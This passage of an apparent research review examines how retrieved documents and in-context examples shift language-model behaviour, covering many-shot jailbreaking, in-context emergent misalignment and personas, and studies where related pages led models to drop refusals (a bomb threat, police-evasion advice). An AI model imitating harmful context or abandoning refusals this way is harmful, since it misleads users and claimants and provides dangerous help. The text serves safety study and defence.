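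Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary safety training mainly changes the prior. According to Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the many-shot work, fine-tuning the models to resist only increased the number of examples needed, and the scaling law stayed the same. Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought it back.

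Interpretability research fits this reading. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the internal directions for character traits form early in pre-training and still steer the model after post-training, which mostly strengthens or weakens them. A trait that post-training has weakened is therefore still present, and the context can strengthen it again.

Fine-tuning can also push the prior in the wrong direction. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their Hitler facts, then tried to reverse the effect by putting ordinary assistant answers in the context. These counterexamples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. We would expect this if each pass moved the prior further, so that the same amount of contrary evidence was no longer enough to offset the shift.

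Some evidence suggests that training can also change the rate. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including conversations where a long run of bad answers ended in a proper one. Afterwards, additional bad examples had much less effect, and on some tests none. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before. The slope they measured is not identical to γ, but their result is hard to explain as a change in the prior alone.

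Arora and colleagues also found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, had effects beyond the prior in their toy models. It altered the probabilities the models gave to examples of each behaviour, including the one it was supposed to encourage, and the Bayesian formula fitted less well as training continued.

It seems likely, then, that general safety training mostly lowers the prior, and that training aimed at long runs of bad examples can slow the accumulation of evidence. It is uncertain how far the second result extends, because Ackerman and Panickssery tested one small model with at most 48 examples, and providers have had since 2024 to train their larger models against the same problem.

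For retrieval, a lower prior may be enough to prevent the change in behaviour. An attacker who controls the whole prompt can keep adding examples until the model's behaviour changes, but the search tool described earlier adds at most 20 chunks per search by default. If each chunk counted as one example in the worked case, 20 chunks would raise the probability that the assistant discourages a valid claim to 18% with a prior of −6, but to only 0.05% with a prior of −12. The limit protects less if the assistant runs several searches for one question, or if old results stay in the context as a session goes on.

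### From questionnaires to claims files

Treating each retrieved chunk as a full example is almost certainly too pessimistic. In the persona tests, every example showed the model apparently giving the same kind of answer it was about to give again. A page of the claims manual contains no such answer, and the tests don't establish whether documents influence a model as strongly as demonstrations do. Ackerman and Panickssery found that the bad examples had less effect without the standard markers of the model's own earlier answers, which retrieved passages normally lack too.

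Business documents are also mixed. Bigelow and colleagues tested only contexts in which every example supported the persona, but their derivation also covers contradictory examples. The evidence is then the number of supporting examples minus the number of contradictory ones, multiplied by γN^(−α). Suppose the search returns 20 old letters, of which 15 discourage the claimant and 5 are helpful. The net count is 10, the evidence is 10/√20, or about 2.2, and the probability of the bad behaviour is 2.3%, compared with 18% if all 20 letters were discouraging. If the equation holds for such mixtures, an archive in which a quarter of the letters are good would be much safer than a uniformly bad one. This protection would disappear if the search returned only the bad letters.

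Some material may not be evidence for any persona. Berczi and colleagues found essentially no shift with up to 90 entries about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names. They suggest that a shift requires a coherent character that is well represented in the model's pre-training data. Tables of excesses and exclusions look more like those lists of dishes than like a biography. Hundreds of letters in the voice of a grudging claims department might cause a shift, since that character probably does appear in the pre-training data.

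Even when documents carry evidence, it is unclear what to count. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a list or as totals of heads and tails, and then measured how far 16 new tosses moved the models' estimates. An ideal observer would treat the earlier results as worth 64 tosses in either form. Nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the totals as worth between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

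A memo summarising twenty complaints could therefore have more influence than the complaints themselves, or much less. Li and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they found that the error has no consistent direction, so a tester could not correct for it with a fixed factor.

The order of evidence also matters, although the equation doesn't include it. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judged a legal case as evidence arrived in stages. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply. If evidence simply added up, further evidence for a conclusion could not lower its probability, however weak that evidence was. The effect persisted when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

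Models can also react too little or too much to evidence. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models a series of coin flips and compared their predictions with the correct ones. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and the larger models often became too confident.

Reasoning before answering removes much of this error. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered directly and did far better when they could reason and run code. In the coin experiments by Li and colleagues, three of the open models, after reasoning through the counts, gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw a list of tosses or only the totals. Among current proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both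 forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol still gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight of the list.

More accurate inference should make a model's behaviour easier to predict, but it would not necessarily make the model safer. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with the prior in the worked case would also reach the crossover point. It could help if a model kept what it infers from the context separate from how it decides to act. For example, it might correctly infer from a stack of old letters that this claims department discourages small claims, and still not discourage them itself. The coin experiments test only whether a model infers what is true, and the persona questionnaires measure only how it answers.

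The word "belief" in the title of the paper by Bigelow and colleagues can obscure the difference between what a model says and what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, induced historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B with up to 32 biographical facts in the context. The facts changed what the model said but had little effect on its internal representation of which statements are true. Berczi and colleagues likewise describe the personas they induced through context as largely role-play. A claimant who gets a bad answer will not care whether the assistant was playing a part, but it could matter for predicting the next answer. A model that is playing a part might drop it when the subject changes, and the equation would miss this because it counts only the examples.

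## The same material learned from weights and from context

A fair comparison of fine-tuning and retrieval gives a model the same material by both routes. Most experiments on fine-tuning and in-context learning used different data, models and tests, any of which could explain a difference in results. The closest comparisons suggest that models reason more flexibly with facts in their context than with facts learned through fine-tuning. They also suggest that retrieved text changes a model's behaviour much more when the software presents it as behaviour to continue than as information.

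### Facts by either route

Suppose the claims manual says that escape-of-water claims go on Form H7. Anyone who has read that sentence can say which form to use for a burst pipe and what Form H7 is for. A model fine-tuned on it may answer only the first question, because it has learned to produce the words in one order. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, and separately put the same facts in the context of the original model (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*). One dataset had 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. The test gave a description and asked for the name of a celebrity whose name had always come before the description in the training sentences. The original model, with the sentences in its context, was nearly always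 right. The fine-tuned model was nearly always wrong because, whatever the question, it chose names that had come last in other training sentences.

In-context learning was only moderately better than fine-tuning on another dataset, 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects. The fine-tuned model also did better than chance on reversed facts in this dataset, perhaps because other articles supported the same conclusion. Both methods did poorly when the articles gave only one fact about a category. A claims manual repeats and cross-references its rules, so it probably resembles these articles more than it resembles a list of unrelated celebrities.

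Changing the training data can also close the gap, so the gap isn't a fixed limit on what weights can store. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training data in its context and write out what followed from it, such as the reversed version of each fact. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences often worked better than in-context learning. All of these results come from one model and mostly from tests with nonsense words, which may have made the in-context task harder than real words would.

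Fine-tuning can work better than in-context learning for learning a pattern, as opposed to a set of facts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models strings of symbols from artificial grammars. They tested whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with one error. Fine-tuning did better in most models when the test strings came from the same grammar. When the researchers changed the grammar's rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

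Their results also suggest that what one model learns from its context may be a poor guide to what another will learn. With enough examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With up to 32 examples in the context, the model families' average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.78, and the choice of symbols affected the score even when the grammar stayed the same. But these models had at most 13 billion weights and no instruction tuning, so commercial models could well be more consistent.

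### When the right example is missing

Another weakness of retrieval is that the model can only use what the search finds. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using 64 programming problems and a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They fine-tuned one copy on written solutions to all 64. For the in-context version, they gave the original model one solved problem along with each test problem. The table shows how often each version solved the test problem. The fine-tuned copy used in this comparison had learned the original problems about as well as the in-context version.

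| Test problem | Original model | One solved problem in the context | Fine-tuned on the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solved problem itself | 26% | 65% | 61% |
| The same problem in another programming language | 24% | 57% | 41% |
| The same problem with a different story | 29% | 63% | 31% |
| A different problem of the same type | 24% | 17% | 19% |
| An unrelated problem | 22% | 10% | 22% |

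Putting a problem in a new story removed almost all the benefit of fine-tuning, while the model with the solution in its context still recognised the underlying problem. But an example that didn't match made the model do worse than having no example at all. Search can often find a matching example. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model choose from the 64 problems, it found the match for every reworded problem, while embedding search did worse as the wording moved further from the original.

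The narrow results in the last column come from training a model to imitate written solutions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for any program that passed the tests. That copy performed about as well on the original problems, but it improved on all five kinds of test and solved 35% of the unrelated problems. A business that fine-tunes on its own documents or past answers is usually training by imitation.

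### Flexible use of good and bad guidance

Flexible generalisation helps alignment when the guidance is good. If the manual forbids asking for medical records without consent, the insurer wants the assistant to apply the rule to GP's letters too, even though the manual doesn't mention them. A model that has only memorised the rule's wording might not do this.

The same ability makes bad guidance more harmful. Suppose an old memo tells staff to discourage claims under £500 because they cost more to process than they pay out. A model with the memo in context could combine it with a table of processing costs and work out which other claims to discourage, whereas a model fine-tuned on the memo might only repeat its advice about claims under £500.

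But inferring what a memo implies is different from acting on it, and the tests with celebrities and programming problems don't measure whether a model adopts the attitude of what it reads. Attitudes may well spread differently from facts. Fine-tuning generalised poorly from one word order to another in the celebrity test, yet fine-tuning on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment in unrelated conversations. Testing for emergent misalignment is therefore a better way to find out whether bad material in the context alone can change a model's general conduct.

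### Emergent misalignment without fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues reported in their conference slides that they could not reproduce emergent misalignment with in-context learning. If that had held for other models and data, retrieval would have avoided one of the most worrying effects of fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found that examples in the context can cause emergent misalignment in the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen model families. With 16 examples of bad behaviour in a narrow domain, between 1% and 24% of answers to harmless, unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Sometimes two examples were enough to produce misaligned answers. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent the effect.

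Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. Telling the models to put safety first reduced misalignment, and telling them to put the context first increased it. Their explanation fits the results, but "following the context" could mean several things, including answering correctly from a retrieved page and copying the previous speaker's tone.

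In a related effect, which researchers call "weird generalisation", narrow and often harmless data change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Berczi and colleagues found that harmless facts about Hitler, given in context, led both Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 to take on his persona, though GPT-4.1 kept more of its usual values. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than Llama to facts about the Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film. It gave evil answers about 44% of the time after a single example, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. A model that resists one persona may therefore be highly susceptible to another.

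Context, like fine-tuning, can also make a persona depend on a marker. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler with ordinary assistant answers and put a marker around the Hitler facts only. Llama almost always answered as Hitler when the question had the marker, and stayed closer to its usual persona when it didn't. Moving the marker to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern. A distinctive letterhead on one department's old replies could conceivably work as a marker, though nobody seems to have tested that.

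The lists of cities, dishes and bird names caused no shift in behaviour when placed in the context, but they had caused weird generalisation when earlier researchers fine-tuned models on them. Fine-tuning may pick up weaker patterns because it goes over the data repeatedly and changes the model a little each time. If so, a customer's archive could contain patterns that are harmless when retrieved but harmful when a model is fine-tuned on them.

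The effect also seems to depend on whether the model gets the facts from its weights or from context. A reader of the post put 15 of the questions and answers about Hitler into one user message and asked Llama 3.3 70B about gender roles. In the two responses the reader quoted, the model discussed the person described rather than speaking as him. Two responses are weak evidence, though Berczi and colleagues said they had seen similar ones. A larger and better controlled experiment found the same kind of difference.

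### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a model the same harmful answers in two forms. The demonstration form paired each of eight questions with a reckless answer, then ended with a new question and an open slot for the model's answer. The document form presented the same answers word for word, without their questions, as excerpts to consult.

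The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The harmful answers gave either risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each subject, the researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers and tested each set in both forms on 64 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the responses and counted one as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

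With the financial advice, 30.6% of responses were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With the sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was in the same direction in all twenty sets of answers. When someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model with the demonstrations recommended cutting off friends and family at home, while the model with the documents suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people.

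The result is robust for this model. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers removed every question related to money, danger, health or crime. The gaps also persisted with new questions and across four layouts, but one layout, a plain transcript, produced 11.4% misaligned responses from the sports documents. People who labelled 320 responses without knowing which form had produced them found almost the same rates as the model judge.

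Documents and demonstrations differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues varied the presentation step by step. The table gives the results for one set of financial answers, with 128 responses in each row.

| How the prompt presented the eight harmful answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with an open slot for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
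| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The log, with an instruction to continue its pattern | 52.3% |
| The documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. The misalignment rate was high when the prompt cued the model to continue the text's pattern, either with a slot for the next answer or with an explicit instruction. Harmful content was also necessary. When the researchers replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of the same length and told the model to continue their pattern, none of the responses were misaligned.

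The 68% could be ordinary instruction-following, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt instructed the model to keep the "attitude" and "decision rule" of the documents as well as their style, and a model that obeys will give reckless answers. In a similar experiment, describing a reckless persona in the prompt, without any examples, produced 68.8% misaligned responses. The effect of the demonstrations is more surprising because they contained no instruction to imitate anyone.

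Misalignment unexpectedly fell when the model was given more than eight examples. In a test with one set of financial demonstrations, about 40% of scored responses were misaligned when the model saw two, four or eight examples. The rate dropped to 27% with 16 and below 15% with 32 or more, because the model refused more often. With documents, the rate stayed at zero throughout. The decline with demonstrations doesn't fit the S-shaped curve from the Bayesian model, which would rise or level off. Because the test used only one set, the decline could come from the particular examples added, but it suggests that a long run of reckless advice can make a model more cautious.

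### Differences between models

The gap doesn't appear in every model. xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations and never after documents. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, showed a weaker effect with one type of material and almost none with another. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses in either form. A group of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

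The test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had only 32 responses per condition, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be several percent. The test still suggests that these models are much less susceptible than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed in 40.6% of its responses in the same test. Afonin and colleagues found that larger models were usually more susceptible, but these results suggest that a capable model need not be, and a provider's training probably matters a good deal.

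Models also differ in how they treat the source of a text. Liu and colleagues put harmful answers either in the model's own earlier turns or in tool results, which is how many systems deliver retrieved passages. Without an instruction to continue the pattern, both placements led to less than 5% misaligned responses. When they added the instruction and the harmful answers were financial advice, Gemini's rate rose to 52.4% for its own earlier turns and 44.8% for tool results. Grok's rose to 35.2% for its own turns but only 1.0% for tool results. Grok seems to have learned not to treat tool results as examples for its own behaviour, or at least it acts that way.

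### A test with real retrieval

Most of these experiments placed the harmful text in the prompt by hand. To test retrieval, Liu and colleagues built a corpus with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents on the same subjects, and had a search system choose eight for each question. For finance questions, about two of the eight were harmful on average, and for sports questions, nearly four. The researchers then gave Gemini the same eight documents twice, presented once as evidence and once as behaviour to follow.

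Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions when it treated the documents as evidence, and to 18.8% and 54.5% when it treated them as behaviour to follow. The questions were on the same subjects as the documents, so the unsafe answers mostly show the model repeating the documents' bad advice where it applied.

Misalignment on unrelated questions was rarer. After following the finance documents, the model gave 7 misaligned responses out of 154 coherent ones, on only four questions, compared with none when it treated the documents as evidence. That difference was not statistically significant. For sports, the figure was 11 of 22, a high rate but from very few responses. Real search results, with safe documents mixed in, therefore seem less likely to change a model's general behavior than eight harmful demonstrations in a row.

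A system message can protect against an instruction to continue a harmful pattern. In another experiment, the user's message contained harmful text and an instruction to follow its pattern, sometimes with a false claim of authority. Between 40% and 56% of responses were misaligned. Adding a system message that described the text as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero in all four versions, with 105 responses in each. In a separate check, similar system messages did not stop the model from finding information it needed in the text. This is good evidence for careful labelling in ordinary use, but weak evidence about determined attacks, because Liu and colleagues did not let an attacker adapt to the system message.

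### The same distinction in training

Labelling text as someone else's also reduces its effect in fine-tuning, but apparently by much less. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each copy of a model on about 340 reactions written by someone who held one belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable or worthy. They then had the copies choose replies to different kinds of question, such as why something had happened or what they would do next.

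The copies chose replies that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%. The belief also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both could answer, models trained to see themselves as incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to see themselves as capable. The models didn't become malicious, as they do in emergent misalignment, and still refused at least 94% of harmful requests.

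Wu and colleagues then presented the same sentences in four ways. When Llama-3.1-8B learned them as its own replies, it chose the matching belief 22.0 percentage points more often. The increase was 16.5 points when the sentences were another person's thoughts, 13.8 when they were entries in a diary-like record, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The order was the same for two other models. The worksheet format still produced just over half the effect of the reply format, whereas presenting harmful answers as documents removed almost all of their effect on Gemini.

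The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different behaviours in different models, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce the text in its examples, however that text is labelled. A model that reads a retrieved passage gets no such training, and can use the passage as information without becoming more likely to write that way.

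Context can still produce similar beliefs when the prompt describes them. Wu and colleagues described a belief in the prompt, sometimes with examples from the training data. The best prompt for each model increased choices matching that belief by 6.7 to 21.4 points, and these prompts also reproduced 14 of 16 effects on behaviour. Some of them described the pattern directly, which the training data did not. The results therefore show that prompting can have effects comparable to those of training, but not that the same sentences work equally well in a prompt and in training data.

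Fine-tuning also doesn't always change a model more deeply than context does. Sturgeon and colleagues measured whether models represented a character's false beliefs as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure raised the score by only 0.05, and the model defended the false claims 14% of the time when challenged. In a model with emergent misalignment from fine-tuning, the score for claims such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in the test.

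Sturgeon and colleagues did not measure emergent misalignment produced by context. The evidence that context mostly leads to role-play suggests that such misalignment would be shallower than the kind produced by training. A handler who questions a bad answer might then have a better chance of getting it corrected, but a claimant who receives the answer in a letter can't question the model.

### The manual and the log of past replies

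The insurer's claims manual and its log of past replies are different kinds of input, even if both are in the same corpus. The assistant consults the manual for rules and facts. It can also consult the log for facts, for example when a handler wants to know what the company told a claimant in March. But if the handler asks for a new reply like the old ones, the assistant imitates the behaviour in the log.

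Software can make this change without anyone noticing. A developer might retrieve five similar letters and add the instruction "reply in the same way as these". If the letters are good, this is a sensible way to get a consistent style, and the tests with safe documents suggest little risk. If the letters mislead claimants about their cover, the prompt contains both things that produced misalignment in Gemini. Asking only for the same tone and layout would probably be safer than asking for the same way of handling claims, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

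The insurer can choose a few letters by hand as examples and have the software label the rest as records to consult. The insurer would still need to remove bad guidance from the manual, because a model that treats a harmful memo as evidence can report it accurately to a handler who then acts on it. It should also repeat its tests when it changes models, since Gemini and Grok reacted so differently to the same tool results.

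Labels offer less protection if the insurer fine-tunes a private copy of the model on the letters. The insurer could present the letters as examples from a training course, but the results on worksheets suggest that some of their attitude would still get into the weights. Retrieval is safer for an archive of doubtful quality, as long as the software doesn't prompt the model to imitate the archive.

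The most likely failure in retrieval is also narrower than the term "emergent misalignment" suggests. In the test with a real search system, harmful documents affected answers on the same subject more clearly than answers on other subjects. An insurer whose archived letters mistreated claimants has more reason to worry that its assistant will mistreat them too than that it will become malicious in general.

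## Why ordinary documents can weaken refusals

Liu and colleagues tested whether harmful documents spoil a model's answers to harmless questions. Retrieval can also go wrong when the question is harmful and the documents are ordinary. A model that refuses to explain how to forge a repair invoice may explain it if it is given a few pages about invoices along with the question. Those pages contain no planted instructions, which would be a separate problem, and no examples of a model complying.

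### Harmful questions with Wikipedia attached

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered every question twice, once from its own knowledge and once with the five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest. The instructions differed only in whether they told the model to use its own knowledge or the documents. A third version that allowed both gave almost the same results as the documents alone. Llama Guard 2, a model Meta trained for the task, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

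Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when given the passages. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and these answers spread from 7 of 16 categories of harm to all 16. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed at about 1%.

Wikipedia rarely supplied the harmful answers, which appeared in only 5.3% of the sets of five passages, mostly in response to questions about malware. An and colleagues had two models look for such answers, then reviewed by hand the ones both had flagged. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers with each kind of set.

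| Model | No documents | Safe set | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is the average of the last two columns, weighted by how common each kind of set was:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

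Unsafe answers were four times as likely with an unsafe document set as with a safe one, but unsafe sets were so rare that 82% of unsafe answers came from safe sets. Removing every harmful passage from the corpus would have lowered the rate of unsafe answers only to about 7.9%, still more than twenty times the rate without documents.

"Safe" here means that the passages didn't answer the harmful question, though the search had chosen them because they were about the same subject. For example, one request was for a guide to evading the police in a car chase, and the search returned passages on the history of car chases and on the GPS trackers that police attach to fleeing cars. The model turned the information about trackers into advice on using GPS to get away. In other cases, models did not follow the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from their training.

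Gemma-7B was an apparent exception, with its rate of unsafe answers falling from 3.4% to 2.2% when it was given safe passages, but it also had trouble using the passages. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions with passages that contained the answers, it refused 22% of the questions and got only 42.5% right. It often wrongly treated the passages as irrelevant. A business that sees few unsafe answers from a retrieval system should therefore check that the model can use the documents.

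These increases are much smaller than the worst results from fine-tuning, where more than 70% of answers could be unsafe. They also last only while the passages are in the context. But a customer has to decide to fine-tune a model, whereas a retrieval system may add passages to any question.

### Answers, topics and unrelated pages

When a search engine picks the documents, their subject, content and length all vary from question to question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supplied the documents directly so that they could separate these effects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help to answer. They then put 346 of these questions, on subjects from fraud to explosives, to five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each model received each question in four conditions:

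- No documents.
- Answer-bearing: one article that contained at least part of the harmful answer.
- On-topic: usually three articles on the same subject, without the answer.
- Random: usually three articles on harmless, unrelated subjects, such as arboretums.

The table shows how often each model gave the specific harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random |
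|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An answer can be harmful without matching the source article, so three automated judges also voted on whether each response was unsafe. By this measure too, answer-bearing articles led to the most unsafe responses in every model, and random articles led to the fewest. On-topic articles kept the rate of unsafe responses near or below its usual level in Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but raised it slightly in Phi-4 and much more in Qwen.

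Qwen refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given on-topic articles, it noted that they didn't contain the information but described the process anyway. When given random articles, it again noted that the information was missing, but didn't describe the process.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a longer context does not weaken refusals by itself. They are probably right, but the test with random articles is weaker evidence than it seems. The prompt told the models to answer only from the documents, and many declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was dangerous. The random articles could also be much shorter than the on-topic ones. In the published sample record, they total about 8,000 characters, compared with 34,000 for the on-topic articles. Stronger evidence is that a single article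 containing the answer weakened refusals far more than three on-topic articles did.

The fraud chapter is the most sensitive part of the insurer's claims manual. A list of the mistakes that give away a forged invoice helps claims handlers spot forgeries, but it would also help a forger avoid those mistakes. The insurer could keep the chapter in a separate corpus that only the fraud team's assistant can search.

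### Pages that argue against the request

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested whether warnings in a document, such as those against fraud in a chapter on fraud, make a model more careful. They matched 1,405 real web pages to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and rated each page's stance from 1 (it opposes the request) to 5 (it provides what was requested). Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, received a request together with a page's address, fetched the page and answered. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

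The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.91 with pages that provided what the request asked for, and 2.25 with pages that opposed it. Nawal and colleagues describe the rise from 1.80 to 2.25 as a 25% increase in harmful compliance, but this doesn't mean that the models complied with 25% more requests, because the figure is the increase in the average score. Scores rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five.

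In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a convincing bomb threat when it had no page. After fetching a fire warden's guide to evacuating a building, it wrote the threat and added a note that such threats are illegal. It apparently still recognised the request as harmful, much as fine-tuned models can after they stop refusing.

The page's subject mattered most. When the researchers replaced the pages with irrelevant ones, the average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page at all. They also measured how likely two Qwen models were to begin their answer with a refusal, using 50 requests for which an opposing page had made the answers more harmful. The table gives the average probabilities.

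| What the model received with the request | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| The opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| The opposing page with neutral words in place of the harmful subject's vocabulary | 65% | 81% |
| An unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

The model fetched the unrelated page with the same tool, so neither length nor tool use can explain most of the drop in refusals. The rewritten page kept its warnings and sentence structure, which suggests that the subject's vocabulary triggers the effect. All of these requests already showed the effect, so the size of the drop isn't typical.

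The opposing pages seem to have led the models to share knowledge that they already had and would normally have withheld. Most of the harmful detail did not come from the pages, which scored about 2 on the same 1 to 5 scale, while the answers to these requests scored above 4. Nawal and colleagues also had the two models answer with their refusals disabled and no page in the context. In 21 of 25 cases, the answer given with an opposing page shared more words with this unrestricted answer than with the page.

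Warnings may still help, since the opposing pages led to less harm than the pages that gave instructions. But the two kinds of page also differed in length, source and style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the warnings.

### Fetching and answering in one step

How the page reaches the model matters too. Nawal and colleagues delivered the same pages in three ways and compared the average scores:

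| Delivery | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page text pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model fetches the page first and receives the harmful request in the next turn | 2.44 |
| Model receives the request, fetches the page and answers in one turn | 2.66 |

Most of the increase occurs regardless of how the model gets the page. Fetching the page and answering in one turn adds another 0.22 compared with fetching it beforehand, and results were worse with this approach in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to carry it out by fetching a page.

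To test whether the extra turn simply gives the model another chance to refuse, the researchers put a harmless exchange before the one-turn version. This achieved only about a third of the reduction from fetching the page beforehand. Fetching first also raised accuracy on trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%.

The insurer can't easily copy this arrangement, because its assistant has to read a question before it knows what to search for. A model that decides whether to search, as in the current version of OpenAI's file search, works in the one-turn way. An older pipeline in which software selects the passages is closer to pasting text into the prompt. Returning chunks instead of whole pages offers little protection. In a test of six models, 22% of answers were harmful without a page, 47% with a full page, and 45% with the five chunks that best matched the request.

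### Does the content of the documents matter?

These results seem to contradict an earlier paper, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, in which Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argued that the loss of safety is largely independent of what a model retrieves. They gave five small models a search tool and tested them on several sets of prompts, including 200 unsafe ones from XSTest. Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of these without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of two web search agents. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 96%, 85% and 89%.

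In Llama 3.2 3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the loss. Retrieving up to ten documents at each of four search steps made things only slightly worse, and a more accurate search, if anything, made them slightly better. Yu and colleagues inferred that retrieval itself was the cause. But they varied only the number of documents and the accuracy of the search, and never deliberately supplied unrelated documents. A search based on a harmful question will usually return something on its subject, so even one document could have supplied the trigger that Nawal and colleagues later identified. Adding search also changed the instructions to tell the model to search and summarise.

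An and colleagues did find that the number of documents mattered. One passage could change a model's behaviour, and more passages tended to make it less safe. They used different models, and their passages came from a single search for the question itself. Later search steps may return pages less closely related to the harmful request, which would have less effect.

### Four explanations

Models learn to refuse harmful questions mostly in plain conversation, and An and colleagues suspect that this habit may not carry over to tasks that ask them to combine information from documents. But then unrelated documents should weaken refusals too, and they do so only a little or not at all. This evidence better fits a narrower explanation, that safety training includes too few harmful questions accompanied by relevant documents.

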